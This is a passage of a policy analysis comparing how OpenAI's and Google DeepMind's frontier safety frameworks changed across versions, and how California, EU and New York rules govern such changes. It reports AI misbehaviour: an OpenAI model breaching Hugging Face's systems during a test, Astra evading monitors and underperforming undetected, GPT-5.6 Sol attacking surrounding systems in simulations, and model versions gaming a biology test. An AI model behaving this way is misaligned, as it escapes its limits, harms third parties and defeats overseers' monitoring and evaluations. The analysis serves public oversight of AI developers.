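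Readers on AI safety forums had praised the beta's requirement, later dropped, to test at every doubling of compute, because researchers had seen a new ability emerge fully over a fivefold increase. Under the doubling rule, OpenAI would have tested at least twice during such an increase, compared with once under the fourfold rule in Anthropic's first policy. One forum reader praised the beta but then withdrew most of that praise, hoping that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the final version.

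OpenAI changed its tests mainly because its models now improve often, sometimes without a major new training run. It wanted automated tests that could keep up, backed by slower expert studies. This explains the automation, but not why OpenAI stopped promising tests at fixed points during training, since automation should make those tests easier to run.

### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

Under the beta version of the framework, OpenAI measured the effect of safeguards by running the same tests before and after adding them. Suppose a model without safeguards can coach a novice through making a weapon and is rated high. OpenAI then trains it to refuse, and it refuses every question when retested. Its rating falls to low, but the retest doesn't measure how long a determined attacker would need to get around the refusals.

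OpenAI rightly called this approach "flawed" in the version 2 changelog. Under the new method, staff list the plausible routes to severe harm and choose safeguards for each. They then decide how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. A Safeguards Report sets out the results and the remaining risk, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

The measurement improved, but the published standard became vaguer. Outsiders could apply the definition of "Medium", which for cyberattacks meant roughly a model that saves skilled attackers time on tasks they can already do. "Sufficiently minimize" has no such definition, and OpenAI said its list of example safeguards was not a definitive checklist. OpenAI could have adopted the better method and kept a stated limit on the remaining risk. It described the new requirements as stronger, which is true of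 the work staff must do but not of the promise to the public.

OpenAI also wrote in the changelog that it was removing the "low" and "medium" levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This explanation is odd because medium was the highest risk level at which the beta allowed a release.

### The clause about rivals

Version 2 lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to another developer. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the other company has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability in a tracked category, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's own. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

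- It assesses that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to validate this.

The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's is a real limit, and Anthropic's 2024 exception had no similar requirement. But if the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard meets it. The restriction then depends mostly on the judgment about overall risk. OpenAI makes that judgment itself, and its own contribution to the risk may seem small if a dangerous system is already available elsewhere.

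OpenAI described the clause fairly in its announcement, though it mentioned only rivals that release a system and left out the duty to share information. The changelog is less helpful because its entry begins "Clarify our focus on marginal risk" and refers to "maintaining responsible safeguards" without mentioning that OpenAI may lower them.

When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. None of the three conditions applies to that judgment. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a rival had already raised the baseline risk, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce it. OpenAI didn't cite the clause in its announcements of Astra, the 2026 model that reached the Critical level.

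### Who may change the framework

In the beta, anyone proposing a change had to submit the new text with a summary of the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the case, OpenAI's leadership decided, and the board could overrule the decision. Version 2 keeps the same decision-makers but drops the requirement to present evidence on both sides. In the changelog, OpenAI wrote only that it had clarified its governance process.

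OpenAI added a requirement to review the framework at least once a year, but didn't promise to publish a changelog for future versions or to give notice before they take effect. The chief executive or their designee appoints the members of the advisory group and can act without the group's participation.

### When the reading changes and the text stays

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as its first model with High capability for cyberattacks, without definitive evidence that it reached the threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by failing to put in place the required safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Fortune, 2026). The group also argued that this violated California's new AI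 safety law.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had stated in the safety report published with the model that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction.

The dispute concerns one row of a table in version 2. One column describes the risks of a model with High cyber capability, and the next lists the safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that an autonomous model might get around its monitoring. The safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy.

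The layout supports the Midas Project's reading, because the safeguards column, where a reader would look to see what OpenAI must do, doesn't include the condition. OpenAI can reply that each safeguard addresses a particular risk, so it has no purpose if that risk is absent. The framework's appendix partly supports this, because one way to satisfy the misalignment standard is to show that a model can't act autonomously. But showing this is a way to meet the requirement, so OpenAI would still have to produce the evidence. OpenAI had also advertised the model as suitable for "long-running tasks". That is a weaker claim than long-range autonomy as the framework defines it, but close enough that readers could expect a careful answer about whether the model had that capability.

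The Midas Project's position is that OpenAI weakened its framework by adding a condition in a safety report, while OpenAI's is that it only explained the existing text. A redline would show no change in either case, because the framework was still the April 2025 version. OpenAI also published its interpretation alongside the first model it applied to, so nobody could object beforehand. After recognising the ambiguity, OpenAI could have moved one phrase to the next column of the framework and recorded the change.

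An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the model's hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, after the breach, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same protections against misalignment for internal use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

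The breach shows that a model can cause this kind of harm inside a company before anyone has judged it autonomous enough to need watching. It doesn't settle the argument from February, because it happened during an evaluation, which may not count as "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products, which it had switched off for the test, would have prevented it.

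### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model named Astra. The appendix to version 2 of the framework, written in 2025, described only the High standard. OpenAI had written then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability, and that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

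OpenAI paused work on Astra that fell short of new security controls and let other work continue. It disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

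Whether this complied with version 2 depends on what counts as specifying a Critical standard. On a strict reading, OpenAI had to stop all development of Astra until it had written a complete standard comparable to the one for High models. On a looser reading, specifying the controls in August and pausing whatever didn't meet them was enough, and OpenAI could continue the rest. The text doesn't specify who must approve the standard or whether OpenAI has to publish it. OpenAI could also argue that the duty to halt had not yet begun, because it didn't conclude until later that Astra had actually reached the threshold.

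The looser reading is defensible, but it turns a requirement to stop into a requirement to write new rules quickly. OpenAI did commit substantial computing power to its new monitoring, which it estimated used about 20 percent as much as the model activity being watched. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and pass concerns to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as an immediate halt, which is firmer than what OpenAI wrote.

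OpenAI also announced the rewrite in its August statement, promising to "evolve" the framework and saying it needed a broader approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the document dated from 2023. That understates the 2025 revision, which replaced the risk levels, the release rule and much of the testing regime.

### The decision to release Astra

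On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI released the model two days later.

Version 2 governed that decision. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to its April 2025 announcement, quoted the newer cyber threshold about "many hardened real-world critical systems", and relied on a release standard that isn't in the beta. OpenAI therefore reached the Critical level without first making the update it had "expected" to make. This didn't break a promise, because OpenAI had stated only an expectation.

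The finding itself seems sound. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser without suggesting how. It broke into a test build after 29 hours. That build lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts asked for an attack on the official release, and Astra succeeded in another 12 hours. But the security firm Irregular, which tested the model separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If OpenAI had wanted a reason to stay below Critical, it could have relied on Irregular's result or on the beta's old wording about all software.

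It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran further filters and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber features. In simulated tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its normal safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did.

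However, Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers asked it to attempt sabotage, and could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI considered this tolerable because testers had told the model to evade monitoring, and because it otherwise behaved better than its predecessor. Six days after the release, the company added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

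These disclosures are substantial, but readers cannot tell whether the scores were high enough. Version 2 tells staff to set a required level of performance for each safeguard, and OpenAI's announcements did not give these levels for Astra. Under the beta, the company would have had to claim that Astra's cyber risk with safeguards was medium or lower. It might have been able to do so, since the beta accepted restricting a model to trusted users as a possible safeguard. Outsiders could then have compared the claim with a published definition.

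OpenAI was more open about the pass marks in its capability tests, which it keeps outside the framework. In the system card, it explained why it had retired two biology tests. In one, the model had to pick which one of five proteins would bind to a target. The pass mark was 30 percent, and Astra scored zero. OpenAI dropped the test partly because some earlier versions of the model had found the number of correct answers in the name of a software variable. Under version 2, OpenAI can replace such a test without revising the framework, so readers depend on the system card to learn of the change.

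### New practices without a new version

OpenAI kept adding safety requirements after the release. On 28 September, it published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

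On 18 November, OpenAI described its current controls for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has got online. For research jobs, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

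These controls are stricter and more specific than most of version 2. But the nine items that OpenAI listed on its safety news page between 7 October and 9 November didn't include a new framework, and the November post reads as a description of current practice. In May, when OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, it reaffirmed that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Unless OpenAI adds the new controls to the framework, it can relax them without a revision, a changelog entry or a review by the Safety Advisory Group.

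The beta framework promised independent audits, but version 2 made outside testing depend on whether OpenAI considered it warranted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work on site, under published rules for disputes and conflicts of interest. The pilot may be more thorough than the audits OpenAI described in 2023, which could consist of a review of its methods. However, those audits were a standing commitment, whereas OpenAI can end the pilot without changing its framework.

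## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published four versions of its safety policy: 1.0 on 17 May 2024, 2.0 on 4 February 2025, 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest listed in late September, when Rijo (2026) examined it in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Google began with much softer wording than Anthropic and OpenAI, which started with fairly firm rules and later loosened some of them. Google has since made several passages firmer but has also dropped numbers and thresholds, often without telling readers.

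Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then describes the minimum ability a model would need to do so. It also sets an earlier alert threshold, which should warn staff before a model reaches the critical level.

### How the thresholds changed

| Risk | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 and 3.1 | Recommended security |
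|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Helps a non-expert with known biological threats, or an expert with new ones | Helps a low-resourced actor cause mass casualties | Helps low- to medium-resourced actors, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | Level 2, then 2+ in version 3.1 |
| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on weak targets, or helps amateurs with severe attacks | Makes attacks on weak targets far cheaper, or cuts the cost of severe attacks tenfold | Helps with high-impact attacks, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | Level 2, then 2+ in version 3.1 |
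| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Level 2, then 2+ in version 3.1 |
| Faster AI research | Could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress | Can or did speed up progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Did speed up progress substantially from "historical rates" | Level 3 |
| Automated AI research | Does all of it at a fraction of labour costs | Does all of it at a competitive cost | Does the work of "any team" of Google's AI researchers at a comparable cost | Level 4, for the whole industry |
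| Loss of human control | No threshold | Two exploratory levels | Two illustrative levels in 3.0, one lower-tier level in 3.1 | None specified |

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a threshold for models that could rent hardware and sustain copies of themselves. Google removed it in version 2.0 and said in a footnote that its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. In the same revision, Google added chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to the framework but dropped the threshold for helping experts design new biological threats. It gave no specific reason for dropping that threshold.

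Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. Several of those definitions became less precise. Google replaced the tenfold cost reduction for cyberattacks with "sufficient uplift" and did not define "severe scale". But it also changed the cyber baseline from the AI tools of 2024 to a world without generative AI, which makes any given model look more dangerous.

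Google also deleted the threshold for automating attacks on poorly defended organisations. This is defensible, because people with little expertise could already carry out such attacks, but the announcement didn't mention the deletion.

The edit to the AI research threshold may matter more. Under version 2.0, a model met the threshold if it could greatly speed up AI progress, even if nobody had used it that way. Since version 3.0, the acceleration must already have happened. Anthropic's determination in November 2026, which rested on expected progress, wouldn't count under Google's wording. Google can still respond earlier through its alert thresholds. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. Outsiders could once have compared such a finding with a doubling, which Google had offered only as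 an example, but now they have only the word "substantially" to go by.

### What Google added

Google introduced the manipulation threshold in September 2025, five months after OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework. Google called the threshold exploratory and warned that it might change substantially.

In the misalignment section of version 2.0, Google described two levels of "instrumental reasoning". At the first, a model might be able to evade basic oversight and undermine human control. At the second, it might do so even while Google monitored its written reasoning. Google believed that automated monitoring was "an effective mitigation" at the first level. In version 3.0, Google described monitoring as "one possible mitigation" and called the whole section "illustrative only".

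Version 3.1 made the first reasoning level a firmer rule. Google now calls it a tracked capability level, a new lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. When a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk and add safeguards if internal use would otherwise be unacceptably dangerous. Version 3.1 also added a tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It removed the second reasoning level, which had marked the point at which monitoring stops working.

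### Security recommendations

In version 1.0 of the framework, Google described five levels of security but didn't assign any to a capability threshold. The first level above ordinary industry practice corresponded roughly to level 3 on RAND's scale. In version 2.0, Google recommended only RAND level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks. It isn't clear that this was a reduction, because Google had never promised the higher level for those risks and had taken the earlier numbers from a RAND working paper whose scale may not match the one in the later report.

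Google addressed its recommendations to the whole industry. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) argued that one company's security does much less good if others don't match it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its own rewrite a year later. In version 2.0 of the framework, Google had gone further and warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on what other companies did. Google strengthened the policy in version 3.0 by removing that warning.

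Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets out several ways for a model to pass the security test. Google can apply the recommended security level, or "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, for example because it matches the protection of similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Those alternatives remain in 3.1, so Google can still judge a lower level adequate, which limits the value of the move to level 2+. The move is still an improvement, because the new level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, perhaps including background checks and round-the-clock incident response. By contrast, Anthropic had narrowed its promise about insiders the year before.

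### How the verbs moved

| Subject | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | "Aiming to" test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | "Intend to" test regularly | "Conduct" a risk assessment for the first external release | "Conduct" an assessment before that release, with an exemption |
| Pausing | "Would" pause or take other steps | A response plan "may involve" a pause | No reference to a pause | No reference to a pause |
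| Review before release | A safety case at some safeguard levels | General release "only after" approval of a safety case | Any external release "only after" approval | The same |
| Internal use | Monitoring at some safeguard levels | Monitoring of high-stakes use | For AI research thresholds, large-scale use "only after" approval | "High-risk" use "only after" approval |
| Telling governments | "Exploring" policies | "Aim to" share information | "Aim to" share information | "Aim to" share information |

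The rules for release became stricter. In version 1.0, Google presented a safety case, or structured safety argument, as one of several options. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) required a safety case for every misuse threshold, but only before "general availability", meaning public release for production use without significant restrictions. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to all external releases.

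In version 3.0, Google also allowed reviewers to consider whether rival models were equally capable and less protected. Unlike OpenAI's clause about competitors, Google's doesn't require a public acknowledgement.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) changed the test for internal use from "large scale" to "high-risk". A small team using a model to build Google's security systems now needs approval, but thousands of employees using the same model to draft emails may not. The change tightens the policy in some cases and may loosen it in others, though the new test probably matches the danger more closely.

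Version 3.1 also lets Google skip the capability assessment that 3.0 required for small releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. As a sensible precaution, the responsible internal body must first find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

### Why soft wording leaves little to weaken

Google's commitment to pause disappeared in two steps. In version 1.0, Google wrote that if safeguards weren't ready, it "would" stop deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model from going ahead unprotected. In 2.0, it weakened this by writing that a response plan "may involve" stopping, which left it free not to stop. Google then deleted the sentence in 3.0. A reviewer who compared only 2.0 and 3.0 could correctly conclude that the deletion permitted nothing new.

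Deleting the second reasoning level likewise removed a warning sign but no obligation, because Google had attached no safeguard to it, only a statement that research was under way. A count of weakening edits can therefore make a vague policy look more stable than a strict one, and Anthropic has more such edits on record partly because it promised more.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the framework as exploratory, expected it to change significantly and thought existing models could not yet pose the risks it addressed. The cautious wording reflected how little anyone knew and gave fewer people grounds to feel misled later, but it also left outsiders with little to hold the company to.

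Google's edits can also tighten the policy. In version 3.0, Google listed its conditions for accepting a model's risk after the words "if, for example", which left room for unstated alternatives. In version 3.1, it shortened this to "if". The change log doesn't mention the edit.

### What a reader must do to find a change

Google DeepMind keeps all four versions of its framework available but lists no marked-up comparisons between them. In version 2.0, it explained two changes in footnotes and later logged the correction of a web link, but it didn't log the removal of its testing schedule. In version 3.0, it listed the earlier versions without describing what had changed and left the explanation to the announcement.

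Version 3.1 has the first itemised change log, with six entries. Google added a short note about the version to its September 2025 post instead of writing a new announcement.

For a reader who wants to know when Google must reassess a model after upgrading it, the closest log entry is "Included more detail on our risk management process". The reader has to find the old rule in version 3.0, under "Outline of Our Risk Assessment Process", and its replacement in version 3.1, under "Inherent Risk Assessment". Searching for the old term won't help much, because Google now calls the full test a "critical capability assessment".

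The old rule required Google to reassess an upgraded model if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. The new rule applies only if Google also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google can therefore skip the full assessment of a much more capable version if it believes those reasons still hold. Version 3.0 already gave this concern as the purpose of reassessment, but didn't make it a separate condition. The old duty also ended once Google deployed a more capable model, and the new text drops that limit. The edit therefore weakens the duty in one way and strengthens it in another, which readers couldn't learn from the words "more detail".

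Another unlogged edit changed Google's commitment to revise the framework. Google promised in version 3.0 to update the framework at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it promised only to review it. The edit may have fixed a contradiction, since version 3.0 also said that Google "may" make changes after its yearly assessment.

In both versions, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the revised text, but Google doesn't name them or say that they must approve it. Version 2.0 named three internal councils as examples of bodies that would approve response plans, and version 3.0 removed the names. A GovAI researcher noted in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the new governance section still doesn't identify who can block a release. But the researcher considered 3.1 a meaningful improvement, and was glad that Google has no separate legal compliance document like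 Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. Version 2.0 of the framework was in force at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. At Seoul, Google had pledged to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of its safety evaluations.

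On 16 April, Google published a six-page summary. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that a detailed technical report would follow once the model family was generally available. Dataconomy (2025) reported that AI policy experts Peter Wildeford and Thomas Woodside were disappointed by how little Google had disclosed and noted that it hadn't mentioned the Frontier Safety Framework.

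The dispute continued into August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google had already told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate". It now told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul.

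The critics had to rely on those outside pledges because version 2.0 didn't require Google to publish safety results. Its release rule applied only to models that had reached a critical capability level, and only when they became generally available. The Seoul pledge set no deadline, so Google could argue that a later report would satisfy it. But the critics had the better argument about the pledge's purpose, because people were already using the model, and a report that arrives weeks after release can't help them decide whether to trust it.

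Google has since published a separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon covers both critical and tracked levels and includes sections on independent testing. But version 3.1 of the framework still doesn't commit Google to publishing such reports, so Google could stop publishing them without editing the framework.

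## Laws that govern changes to AI safety policies

Until 2026, AI companies could revise their safety policies under rules they had written for themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for the most advanced models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law of this kind. The rules in California, the EU and New York require companies to disclose and explain certain changes, but not to get a regulator's approval first.

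### What each regime requires

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) imposes its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and how the company updates the framework.

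The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not listed as a signatory. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed update rules of the three regimes.

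New York's rule on changes matches California's almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original. The table uses the amended text from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

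| | California: SB 53 | EU: Code of Practice, safety chapter | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | Enforcement of the underlying AI Act duties since 2 August 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who must comply | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
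| Review | At least yearly | Every 12 months once a model is on the market, or sooner after certain events | At least yearly |
| Changes covered | A "material modification", undefined | Every update | A "material modification", undefined |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days | 30 days |
| Reasons required | Yes | Yes, in a changelog | Yes |
| Who receives the new text | The public | The EU's AI Office in full; the public in summary, where necessary | The public, and a new state office if it makes a rule to that effect |
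| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Large companies can be fined much more in the EU than in California. A company with yearly revenue of $10 billion could be fined $300 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a single violation of California's SB 53. A court could raise that total by finding several violations, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether releasing five models in breach of one rule counts as one violation or five.

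### What counts as a material change

DLA Piper (2025) pointed out soon after SB 53 passed that the law doesn't define "material modification". The company therefore decides first whether a change is material, and the state's attorney general can dispute that decision in court.

A court could ask whether the edit changes what the company must do, which is close to the test Zhu used to count material changes, or whether it changes how well the company controls catastrophic risk. The two tests can give different results, as with Anthropic's 2025 footnote on insiders, which predates the law. The footnote narrowed a duty, but Anthropic could have called it immaterial on the second test because it believed the excluded employees barely affected the total risk.

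OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to comply with these laws, doesn't define the term either. The company's legal department oversees updates. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", but the framework doesn't require either body to approve them.

The EU Code mostly avoids this problem by requiring signatories to record, for every update, a version number, a date, and "how and why the Framework has been updated". Materiality mainly determines when a company must reassess its framework early, for example because a safeguard has become much less effective or a similar model has caused a serious incident. Every assessment must also list the times the company failed to follow its framework and explain why. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed four such lapses in 2024, but signatories must now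 look for them every year.

The public may see little of how a framework changes, because Samwald and colleagues require signatories to publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only "insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The AI Office should therefore receive a complete record of changes, while outsiders get the full text only if a company publishes it for other reasons.

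### Whether a company may still lower its own standard

In California, a company may weaken its safety policy by revising the details. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly explained that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that raises a capability threshold has met the update rule once it publishes the new text with a justification, even if nobody finds the justification convincing. The company must still describe its thresholds, which are among the ten required subjects, but it can set them almost anywhere.

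The duty to follow the published framework adds more protection than the update rule does. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a company that ignores its own threshold, whereas a company with a purely voluntary policy risked only criticism. A company that wants to do less than its framework requires must therefore change the text first, and critics can find that change.

SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a change to its safety framework but doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime. If the new version binds from the day of adoption, a company could lower a safeguard, release a model under the lower standard and publish the change afterwards. An edit made eight days before a release, as Anthropic's insider footnote was, could stay unpublished until 22 days after the release. The better reading is probably that the company must follow the published version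 until it publishes the new one, since the law requires companies to publish the framework they follow, but a court would have to settle this. Anthropic's own policy sets a stricter deadline, requiring publication by the day a change takes effect.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a company manages it, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. A company that removes a safeguard and calls the edit a "clarification" could break this rule even if it publishes the change on time. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the rule would be hard to apply where the old text was ambiguous.

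These duties give companies a reason to promise less. A company can be liable for breaking a firm commitment but not for writing a vague one, so a cautious lawyer would replace "will" with "may" wherever the law allows. For example, OpenAI writes in its legal framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which would be very difficult to violate because it permits OpenAI to seek input without requiring it.

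There is a serious case for this light approach. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, argued in December 2025 that transparency laws should avoid locking in technical methods "that may not make sense over time". Companies have already had to replace tests that became too easy for newer models, and a legislature would have struggled to choose better ones. But lawmakers could have left the methods unspecified and still required outside review when a company loosens a threshold.

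The EU Code goes further by allowing a signatory to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes in its tests and for safeguards that fail. The signatory must define measurable risk tiers and justify why using them keeps the risk acceptable. It still writes the tiers itself, but the Commission can reject its reasoning. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. Reducing safeguards could therefore be illegal in the EU even if the signatory announces the change openly.

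The effect of these rules depends largely on what the Commission considers adequate. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best available. If several leading companies loosened the same safeguard, each could cite the others as evidence that its standard was normal. The Commission could answer that the Code also requires precaution where the science is incomplete, and that the AI Act's duties apply whatever the industry does.

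### Legal frameworks beside voluntary policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a legal document separate from their safety policy. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its "voluntary safety policy", which may go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of a Safety & Security Framework for the EU. OpenAI therefore appears to have three relevant texts, one of which outsiders can read only in summary.

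Keeping voluntary safety commitments separate from legal requirements lets a company set ambitious or experimental goals without risking a lawsuit if they turn out to be impractical. If every voluntary promise became enforceable, companies would probably make fewer of them. OpenAI also notes that its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, so it can apply to a dangerous model that the law doesn't cover.

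In some areas, compliance frameworks go further than the voluntary policies. Anthropic assesses cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and harmful manipulation under its compliance framework, but the thresholds in its voluntary policy cover none of these. This partly answers a question Williams and Freund raised about the 2026 rewrite, since the compliance framework still covers nuclear and radiological risks.

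The EU's rules have also brought manipulation back into OpenAI's formal risk assessments. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the EU Code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI now includes this risk in the legal framework, though it calls its approach "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The Code requires measurable tiers for the risk. OpenAI's public summary contains none, though the fuller text may define them.

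### Which edits escape the legal duty

The law gives some protection to a rule that appears in both a company's voluntary policy and its legal framework. OpenAI's highest cyber tier in the legal framework closely matches the Critical threshold in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, and both documents use the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for assessing help with biological weapons. If OpenAI loosened these thresholds only in the Preparedness Framework, it would still have to follow the legal framework.

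Promises that appear only in the voluntary document lack this protection. In that document, OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards, and to announce any reduction it made because of a rival. The legal framework contains neither promise, so OpenAI could probably delete both without having to publish a justification under SB 53.

The same gap affects Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the company reworded in April and July 2026. Anthropic lists automated research among the risks covered by its Responsible Scaling Policy but not among those in its compliance framework. SB 53 therefore probably didn't require Anthropic to explain those edits, although the company did explain them. Anthropic's Roadmap goals are even less closely tied to the compliance framework.

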